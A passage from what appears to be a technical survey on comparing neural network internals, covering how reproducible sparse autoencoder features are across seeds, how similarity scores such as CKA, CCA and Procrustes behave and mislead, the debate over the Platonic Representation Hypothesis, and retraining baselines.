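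This conclusion is well supported only for the first two layers. In the other three, the error was between 0.43 and 0.48 even without a penalty. The strongest penalty, which leaves the map almost no inputs to use, gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer. Li and colleagues did not know why the unpenalized error was so high in the deeper layers. Those layers may really differ between the networks, or a linear map may be too simple to relate them.

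### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are also poor units of comparison because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It learns to express the activations of a larger, fixed network as sums of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary.

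Let h be a layer's activation vector, with d numbers. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z has F entries and F is usually much larger than d. Each entry of z is a latent. Its row in W_enc determines what it responds to, and its column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

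‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. In the original version, σ is a ReLU and R(z) is the sum of the latents' activations, so the second term penalises using many latents at once. The newer TopK version does not need this penalty because its σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

Requiring latents to be sparse can single out particular directions. Suppose every activation vector is a positive multiple of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A dictionary with those two directions needs only one latent to reconstruct each vector. If the dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees, it needs both latents to reconstruct (1, 0), so it is less sparse. Reconstruction error alone wouldn't distinguish the two dictionaries if latents could be negative.

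The technique grew out of decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers had used it on models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Many hoped that it would "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", a phrase that *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes from earlier work. With such a list for each of two networks, researchers could compare their features mostly by comparing the lists.

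### Two dictionaries for one network

A sparse autoencoder's starting weights are also random, set by its own seed. Paulo and Belrose tested how much this seed matters by training two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Both were trained on one network, so differences between them could not come from differences between networks.

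They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions because two random directions there are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Only 42% of latents were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%, so around 92,000 latents in each had no counterpart in another dictionary of the same network. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the partner the algorithm assigned it responded to fragments of longer words. Training more dictionaries reduced the unshared fraction only slowly.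 With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one still appeared in none of the other eight.

Small dictionaries agree far better. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used only 15 latents to sort the sentences that a reasoning model writes into types. They retrained the dictionary with five seeds and matched 93.3% of latents on average. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared seeds at three sizes, using a Gemini model that turns texts into vectors:

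| Latents | Active per input (k) | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The drop in the last row may not be due to width alone, because k also doubled there, and Paulo and Belrose found that a larger k reduces overlap. Although the share of matched latents falls, the number of matched latents grows 38-fold. Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. They assume that a model builds its representations as sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that under certain conditions a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should then keep these and add rarer ones.

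Of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary, 72.6% had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. A second seed gave 72.7%, and common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones. This is good evidence that dictionaries have a stable core, but it doesn't prove that atomic features exist, which Peng and colleagues assume. The evidence also comes from text embeddings rather than from the inner layers of a model that writes text.

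The training objective matters as well. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared two other kinds of decomposition on a language model with 67 million parameters. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but predicts a layer's output from its input. A parameter decomposition divides the weight matrices themselves into simple pieces, each the product of one vector that reads from the input and another that writes to the output. Training makes the pieces add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given input. For each item in one run, they found the most similar item in a run with another seed, and then averaged these best cosines:

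| Decomposition | Mean best cosine |
|---|---|
| Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained to preserve the network's final output | 0.44 |
| Parameter decomposition, writing and reading vectors | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| Whole pieces before any training | 0.01 |

Whole pieces score lower than their vectors because the cosine between two pieces is the product of the cosines between their vectors. A researcher who cared only about agreement would choose the first method. But Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and they care more about whether the pieces reflect what the network computes. That priority is reasonable, because a method that returned the same wrong answer every time would still score perfectly on agreement.

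### The matching rule can decide the answer

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one trained on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. For 66.6% of latents, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner. Only 2.2% passed when both cosine similarities also had to exceed 0.7. The dictionaries can therefore be fairly described as sharing two thirds of their features or almost none, depending on whether a match must meet that threshold.

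Choosing the same partner twice shows only that it is the best one available. In another pair of dictionaries for this layer, a latent for medical words had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Even so, the small-data dictionary in the first comparison reconstructed activations about as well as the large one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on increasing amounts of data will converge on the same features, provided that training finds the best solution and that only one exists, apart from the order of the latents. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that either condition holds.

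Published agreement figures are therefore hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter count that Paulo and Belrose use. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also testing whether ablating a latent changes the output in the same way as ablating its partner, and recommends reporting how many pairs pass alongside how many have a high cosine. For questions about mechanisms, this test is more relevant than cosine similarity.

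### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

A latent that fails to reappear may be noise, or it may be one of several ways to describe something that every dictionary captures. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by training 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In this setup, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

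Individually, the unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. They were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Even training on 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The older ReLU version had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar sparsity it accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations rather than 89%.

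The control used dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, as it should if stability reflects something GPT-2 has learned. Automatically written descriptions of these latents could still score well, so a high-scoring description doesn't show that a latent is reproducible.

Two dictionaries can have no matching latents and still reconstruct the same activations. If activations are spread evenly over a plane, one dictionary might use directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other dictionary, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7, even though each dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane.

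Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They found the r directions along which the decoder vectors of one seed's unstable latents varied most. These directions captured nearly as much of a second seed's unstable latents as the second seed's own best r directions did. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one dictionary also worked about as well in others.

However, the shared region is quite large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions and the stable ones about 80%. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of any set of vectors on average, so the overlap is informative mainly when r is small.

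A simulation shows that the proposed explanation can work. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of 8 features drawn from a known set of 100. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 features were built into the data, so instability across seeds doesn't show that a feature isn't real. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

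### When a feature seems to be missing from one network

Suppose a researcher trains one dictionary on network A and another on network B, and a latent in B's dictionary that responds to flattery has no match in A's. B may have a feature that A lacks. But the networks could also represent flattery in the same way while the two dictionaries divide it up differently, or A's dictionary could contain a similar latent that just misses the threshold for a match.

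The control is to train several dictionaries on *each* network, with different seeds, and to repeat the matching at several thresholds. Agreement among B's own dictionaries shows how often a latent goes missing when the network hasn't changed. Say there are ten dictionaries per network:

- If the flattery latent reappears in all nine of B's other dictionaries and in none of A's ten, at any reasonable threshold, the networks probably differ.
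- If it reappears in only two of B's other nine, its absence from all of A's means little. A latent with a two-in-nine chance of appearing in any dictionary would be absent from ten of them about 8% of the time, and a large dictionary has thousands of latents to choose from.
- If it has partners in A at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8, while B's own dictionaries agree at both, A has a similar direction but not the same one. Whether A "lacks" the feature then depends on where the researcher draws the line.

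Training both networks' dictionaries from the same seed would undermine the comparison, because shared starting weights can create agreement by themselves. Paulo and Belrose suspect this happened in a study that matched features between layers of the Gemma 2 models using a published collection of dictionaries that all started from one seed.

The residual streams of separately trained networks can differ by a rotation, so the cosine between a direction in A and one in B may mean nothing. Researchers have to match latents by their activations on shared inputs instead. Peng and colleagues did this for two embedding models from different developers, with 131,072 latents each. They found about 11,000 matches at a correlation threshold of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5, so most latents had no match at either threshold. It is unknown how much of this mismatch comes from the models, because the seed comparison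 for a single model stops at 32,768 latents, and almost half failed to match by direction even at that size.

Claims about subspaces are more likely to pass this control. In the example of the plane, both networks use the plane whichever directions their dictionaries contain, so this claim is true of the networks themselves. It is false of the networks that B has a latent at 60 degrees that A lacks, because that difference is only between the dictionaries. Thousands of latents in a space of a few hundred dimensions will normally span all of it, so the researcher has to compare limited groups of latents, or measure how much each network's activations vary within the subspace, and check the result against random subspaces of the same size.

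A subspace claim is also less informative. An auditor who learns that fine-tuning changed how a model uses a 20-dimensional subspace still doesn't know whether the change concerns flattery, and ablating the whole subspace could remove much more than flattery.

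## Similarity scores: what CKA and its rivals measure

The results of matching neurons or latents one by one depend on the matching rule and, for latents, on the dictionary. Similarity scores avoid matching by comparing the activations of two whole layers on the same inputs and reducing the comparison to one number. Researchers use them to find which layers of two networks correspond, to locate where fine-tuning changed a model most, and to test whether larger models are becoming more alike. The most popular score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Other scores often give conflicting results, because each score ignores different changes to a representation.

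### Four scores

Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron. Let Y be the same for the other layer, with the inputs in the same order. The first step is to subtract each column's average, so that every column averages zero.

CKA compares how the two layers arrange the inputs. The dot products between all pairs of rows in X form a table K = XXᵀ, and those in Y form L = YYᵀ. Both tables are n by n, even if one layer has more neurons than the other. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each read as one long vector:

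CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. They also tried a nonlinear version, which gave similar results in most of their experiments, and later work has nearly always used the linear one.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This gives p correlations, where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer, and the score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to sums that account for more of the layer's activity.

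The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two layers of equal width remain after the best rotation or reflection R:

distance² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·S(XᵀY),

where S is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. Researchers usually rescale both tables first so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. The squared distance then runs from 0, a perfect match, to 2.

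The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs are close together. If N(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first layer, and N′(i) is the corresponding set in the second, then

score = average over i of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

| Score | Unchanged by rotation? | Unchanged by rescaling the whole layer? | Unchanged by every invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
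| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance, after rescaling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No, but unchanged by anything that keeps the neighbour sets |

Suppose a layer with two neurons places four inputs at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A second network has the same layer, except that its first neuron's activations are three times as large, so the inputs are at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The next layer can undo this stretch exactly, so the two networks can still compute the same function.

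The first input's dot products with all four inputs are 2, 0, 0 and −2 in the first network, and 10, 8, −8 and −10 in the second. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 40 per row, or 160 in total, so

CKA = 160 / √(32 × 1312) = 0.78.

CCA is 1 because no invertible linear map changes it. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.21. The nearest-neighbour score with k = 2 is 1 because every input keeps the same two nearest inputs. A stronger stretch lowers CKA further, though with two neurons it can't fall below 0.71. In a layer of 100 equally active neurons, an extreme stretch of one neuron would lower CKA to about 0.1, and the next layer could still undo the stretch.

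### The case against ignoring every linear map

The example seems to favour CCA, which ignores invertible linear maps. The theory of equivalent networks shows that a linear step can cancel such a map applied just before it, so a score that ignores these maps should depend only on differences that matter. Kornblith and colleagues accept that these maps don't appear to change how a network operates, but give two reasons for wanting a score that depends on them.

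The first reason is that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps must give the same result for every layer that has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, if the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent. This is because some invertible linear map turns any such set of vectors into any other. With 1,000 images and 2,000 neurons, for example, CCA would find a perfect match between a trained layer and random noise. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, often have layers this wide. Researchers can avoid the problem if they can collect many more inputs than there are neurons.

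The second reason is that the scale of a direction carries information about training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks with different starting weights develop similar large principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. CCA gives two networks the same score whether they agree only on their largest components or only on their smallest.

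CKA turns out to be a weighted form of CCA. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of the first layer, μⱼ the variance along component j of the second, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the inputs' positions along the two. Then

average squared canonical correlation = Σ rᵢⱼ² / p,

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

In the example with four inputs, the variances are 1 and 1 in the first network and 9 and 1 in the second, so CKA is (9 + 1)/(√2 · √82), which is 0.78 again.

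Kornblith and colleagues then proposed a test. Take two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer of the first, the most similar layer of the second should be the one at the same depth. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score picked the right layer:

| Score | Correct layer |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
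| Linear regression of one layer on the other | 45.4% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |

Picking one of the nine layers at random would succeed about 11% of the time. The scores differed much less on transformers, where all of them did clearly better than chance and one form of CCA was among the best. CCA's poor results therefore depend on the architecture.

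The test also assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job, and a score does well on it by matching layers by depth. A score can do that by responding to a few large components of the representations. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, two networks' representations shared only about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. High CKA in such a layer may mean little more than that both networks have learned to separate the same ten classes.

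Kornblith and colleagues' second reason is also about training rather than behaviour. It makes CKA a sensible choice for testing whether two training runs arrange inputs similarly, but the score can still reflect a difference that has no effect on the output, as in the example.

### Deleting components and changing the seed

A good similarity score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) turned this requirement into a series of tests, mostly on BERT, an early language model.

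In one test they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they measured the score between the original layer and the reduced one. They also trained a probe, a linear classifier that tries to read some property from the activations, to tell positive from negative film reviews. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the average difference between networks trained from different seeds. For BERT's last layer, where the probe began at 80% accuracy and guessing gives 50%, they found:

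| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

So CKA registered the loss only when about 23 of the 768 components remained. The weighted formula explains why. When we delete components from a layer and compare it with the original, CKA equals

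√(sum of λᵢ² over the remaining components / sum of λᵢ² over all components).

CKA squares the variances, so small components have little effect on it even when there are many. Suppose a layer has one component with a variance of 10 and 100 components with variances of 0.1 each. The small ones account for half the total variance. Deleting all of them lowers CKA only from 1 to √(100/101), or 0.995, but raises the squared Procrustes distance from 0 to 0.59.

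Projection-weighted CCA has the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues compared BERT models trained from different seeds and found that, by this score, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network, including the first and last. By CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers three steps away in its own network, whereas by Procrustes the gap had to be four or five layers.

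A score that is sensitive to seeds may be detecting real differences in behavior. Ding and colleagues also studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same starting model with different seeds. The copies performed similarly on familiar kinds of sentence, but their accuracy on one set of unfamiliar ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Using only representations of ordinary sentences, the researchers measured each copy's distance from the most accurate copy. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy was 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

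That success did not carry over to networks with different seeds from the start of training. For BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the rank correlations with accuracy on two stress tests were between 0.03 and 0.24. For 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted images, the correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. So for separately trained networks, similarity scores between layers barely predict how similarly the networks will handle unfamiliar inputs. Procrustes had the best average over the language tests (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA), but the margins are small.

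### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

CKA can also change a great deal when behaviour hardly changes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a result about copying a layer's activations and moving some of the points. A fraction ρ of the inputs stay where they are, and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

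ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D.

Here m is the average activation vector of the inputs that stay, and the average in the denominator runs over all inputs x. D is the layer's effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². D equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

The extreme case is a single outlier. Because CKA subtracts column averages, moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so ρ = 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 25, and an outlier whose original activation vector had a typical length, CKA approaches about 0.0005 as the outlier moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved relative to each other. Almost all the variance in the copy then comes from the separation between the outlier and the rest, which accounted for little of the variance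 in the original.

A shift in a layer's activations has no effect on anything the network computes afterwards if the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues demonstrated something similar on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They moved one class's points in the last hidden layer without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved points with over 90% accuracy. Moving the point for one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but that point had to move much further.

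In another experiment, Davari and colleagues trained the network to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen map of the CKA between every pair of its layers. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%. Versions in which all layers had high CKA with each other reached 85.5%, and versions in which all layers had low CKA reached 85.4%. They also made the map look like a Christmas tree, a carrot or a goblin, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the version they examined closely, training had moved a group of points from one class far from the others, much as in the theorem.

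These networks had special training, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces such changes. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that the troublesome transformations may never arise in many applications. But they cite earlier work on large image classifiers in which a few dominant data points caused a pattern of high CKA between late layers. The theorem suggests checking for this by recomputing the score without the inputs that have the largest activations, which takes little compute.

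### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can represent the same pictures as similar just because the pictures themselves are similar. For example, two photographs of the same blue sky are similar before any network processes them, and a network's first layers tend to keep them similar. Cui, Kumar and colleagues describe this as confounding by the inputs in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*.

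They illustrate it with the first layer of ResNet-18. They made two random networks by adding a large amount of noise to every weight of a trained one, and the CKA between them was 0.99. The CKA between a trained network and its fine-tuned version was only 0.95.

Cui and colleagues' correction starts from a third table, K₀, which holds the dot products between the raw inputs. They use regression to find the multiple of K₀ that best fits K and subtract it from K, then do the same for L. After a technical adjustment to make the remainders valid for CKA, they compute the score as usual. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as one would expect.

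In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs in which one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. At each of eight depths, they counted how many trained pairs scored clearly above the random ones. Averaged over depths, ordinary CKA distinguished 24% of the trained pairs and corrected CKA distinguished 50%. Neither distinguished any in the second half of the network, so even the corrected score gives no evidence that the later layers of these trained networks are more alike than those of random networks.

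Kornblith and colleagues reported much lower CKA between trained and untrained networks than between trained ones. This appears to contradict the finding of high CKA between trained and untrained networks, but the score depends on depth and on how the random network is made. Davari and colleagues also found fairly high CKA in early layers among a normal classifier, an untrained one and one that had memorised random labels, although their filters looked completely different.

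A trained network may preserve a similarity between inputs because it is useful for the task. The correction's regression removes that similarity along with the similarity that any network would pass on. Corrected CKA therefore measures only how the networks rearrange their inputs.

### Scores for unrelated representations

Even two layers with nothing in common can get a high CKA. Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We can estimate their CKA by counting:

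1. XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of n independent products, so its square averages n. This gives ‖XᵀY‖² ≈ nd².
2. XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n each, and their squares add up to dn². It has about d² other entries whose squares average n, adding another nd². This gives ‖XᵀX‖² ≈ dn(n + d), and the same holds for YᵀY.
3. Dividing gives CKA ≈ nd² / [dn(n + d)] = d/(n + d).

Two unrelated representations have a CKA score of about 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs, and about 0.89 when there are eight times as many. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call this the width confounder in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They also prove that it affects related representations. In their model, adding neurons while keeping the number of inputs fixed pushes CKA towards 1 whatever the true similarity.

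Real activations are far less evenly spread than random numbers, so their chance level is usually lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly shuffling one network's inputs:

chance level = √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1),

where D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two layers on those inputs. For the random numbers above, each effective dimension is about nd/(n + d), and the formula gives d/(n + d) again. For two layers with effective dimensions of 20 and 1,001 inputs, the chance level is only 0.02, however many neurons they have.

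Effective dimension can change during training even when width doesn't. A training recipe that spreads activations over more directions raises the chance level of CKA, so two recipes may need separate baselines even if their networks have the same architecture. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between networks approaches 1 as their layers widen to 4,096 channels, but chance could account for part of that rise. Chance may also have raised the scores in Cui and colleagues' illustration, which used only 20 images.

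The nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. With k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Depth causes a further problem when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 scores, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The highest of many chance scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, so deeper networks look more alike. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA kept rising as they increased the number of layers per network from 2 to 128.

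They correct both problems by shuffling. For a single pair of layers, the steps are:

1. Compute the score s on the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the first network's activations for one input are paired with the second network's for another, and compute the score again. Repeat at least 200 times.
3. Put all the scores together and find the threshold τ that only about 5% exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

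A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the researcher reports the highest score over all layer pairs, each shuffle must apply the same new order to every layer of the second network. The threshold then comes from the highest score in each shuffle. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest still inflates the result somewhat.

Shuffling gives a baseline for no relationship at all, which two networks that process the same pictures can easily exceed. Shuffling also destroys the similarity that both networks inherit from the inputs, so that similarity still counts as a real match, and the confounding that Cui and colleagues describe remains. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, which lack the structure of photographs.

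### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, one of the best-known claims based on similarity scores. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The most striking evidence came from giving pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model. The better the language model, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the image model's arrangement of the pictures. If the hypothesis is right, a strong resemblance between two networks may reflect only that both are capable, rather than anything specific to how they were built and trained.

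Larger models are usually wider and deeper too, so both confounds could produce the same trend. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of image and language models, taking the highest score over layers as the original work did. They then correlated each score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration:

| Score | Correlation with capability, before | After |
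|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs still scored above chance, so image and language models have something in common. But the trend weakened greatly for scores that depend on the whole arrangement, and remained for the score that depends only on neighbours. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances showed no similarity beyond chance for most pairs. The models therefore place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

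Shi and colleagues (October 2026) argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. When a researcher shuffles the inputs and takes the highest score over all layers, that score usually comes from the layers with the largest effective dimension, because they score highest by chance. These needn't be the layers that match best on the real data. Suppose a small model has a highest score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has 0.50 and 0.30. Calibration turns these into 0.33 and 0.29, so the small model now looks better matched, even though the large model's threshold may come from layers other than those that produced its 0.50.

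They tested this on four families of language models by correlating the highest CKA with model size:

| Family | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the threshold rose at least as fast as the raw score, but it remained in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the trend's direction in any of the four families. They conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges remains an open question.

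That conclusion seems right, though some of the evidence is weak. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results rest on three model sizes each, too few for a correlation to be statistically significant. The trends also depend on how the activations are prepared. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, the original preparation gave correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours, after subtracting the chance level. Simply scaling every activation vector to length 1 gave −1.00 and −0.92. The two teams also disagree about CKA with the small-sample correction. Its trend disappeared under calibration in Gröger and colleagues' analysis, which pooled all the language models, but hardly changed in Shi and colleagues', which examined each model family separately.

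Nearest-neighbour scores can also depend on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), found that the agreement between image and language models collapses on larger sets of inputs if k stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to a change of scale. In a larger set, the ten nearest inputs are much closer, so the score tests finer distinctions. In their own experiment, the typical score for image and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. As a multiple of the chance level, however, it rose from about 2 to about 14. Pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed kept nearly the same score throughout.

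Shi and colleagues explain the whole dispute by ordering the scores by how close a match each requires. If all distances between inputs are the same in two networks, then the ranking of those distances is the same, and so are each input's nearest neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, replacing every distance in one network with its square root would keep all the neighbours but could still lower CKA. Several of the conflicting claims about convergence can be true of the same models because they concern different kinds of agreement.

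### What a high or low score supports

A low score is evidence that two layers arrange the chosen inputs differently, if the researcher has checked for outliers and compared the score with scores from other seeds. It isn't evidence that the networks behave differently. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs and reconstruct them, and found that even with unlimited data, none of 500 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA. The runs had all learned the same function, and their representations differed only because their starting weights did. With a penalty on large weights, pairs of runs agreed reliably, so a change in regularisation alone can raise CKA.

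A high CKA score is evidence that the largest directions of variation agree on those inputs, but smaller directions can differ completely. Suppose a layer's variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and one of them determines whether a language model refuses a request. Deleting that direction lowers CKA with the original layer only from 1 to √0.99, or about 0.995. Deleting a direction that the model never uses lowers it by the same amount.

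No refinement of these scores will identify a mechanism, because they are computed only from the activations of two layers and not from what later layers do with them. If two networks have identical activations at layer 10 but different weights from layer 11 on, every similarity score at layer 10 will be perfect, even if one network refuses all harmful requests and the other refuses none. A score can suggest which layers to examine. But to learn whether the missing direction in the previous example controlled refusal, a researcher has to remove it from a running network and see whether the model still refuses.

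## Retraining experiments: separating the effect of a training change from chance

Training twice with the same recipe produces networks that differ internally. The differences between a network trained with recipe A and one trained with recipe B therefore reflect both the change in recipe and chance, and a better similarity score cannot separate the two. Researchers can find out how much chance contributes only by retraining with the same recipe.

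### How far identical recipes diverge

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) provided 25 copies of BERT trained with similar settings but different random seeds. Different copies can support different conclusions, so a finding about one published BERT may not hold for other models trained the same way.

For models that write text, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but the individual answers were not. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

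κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

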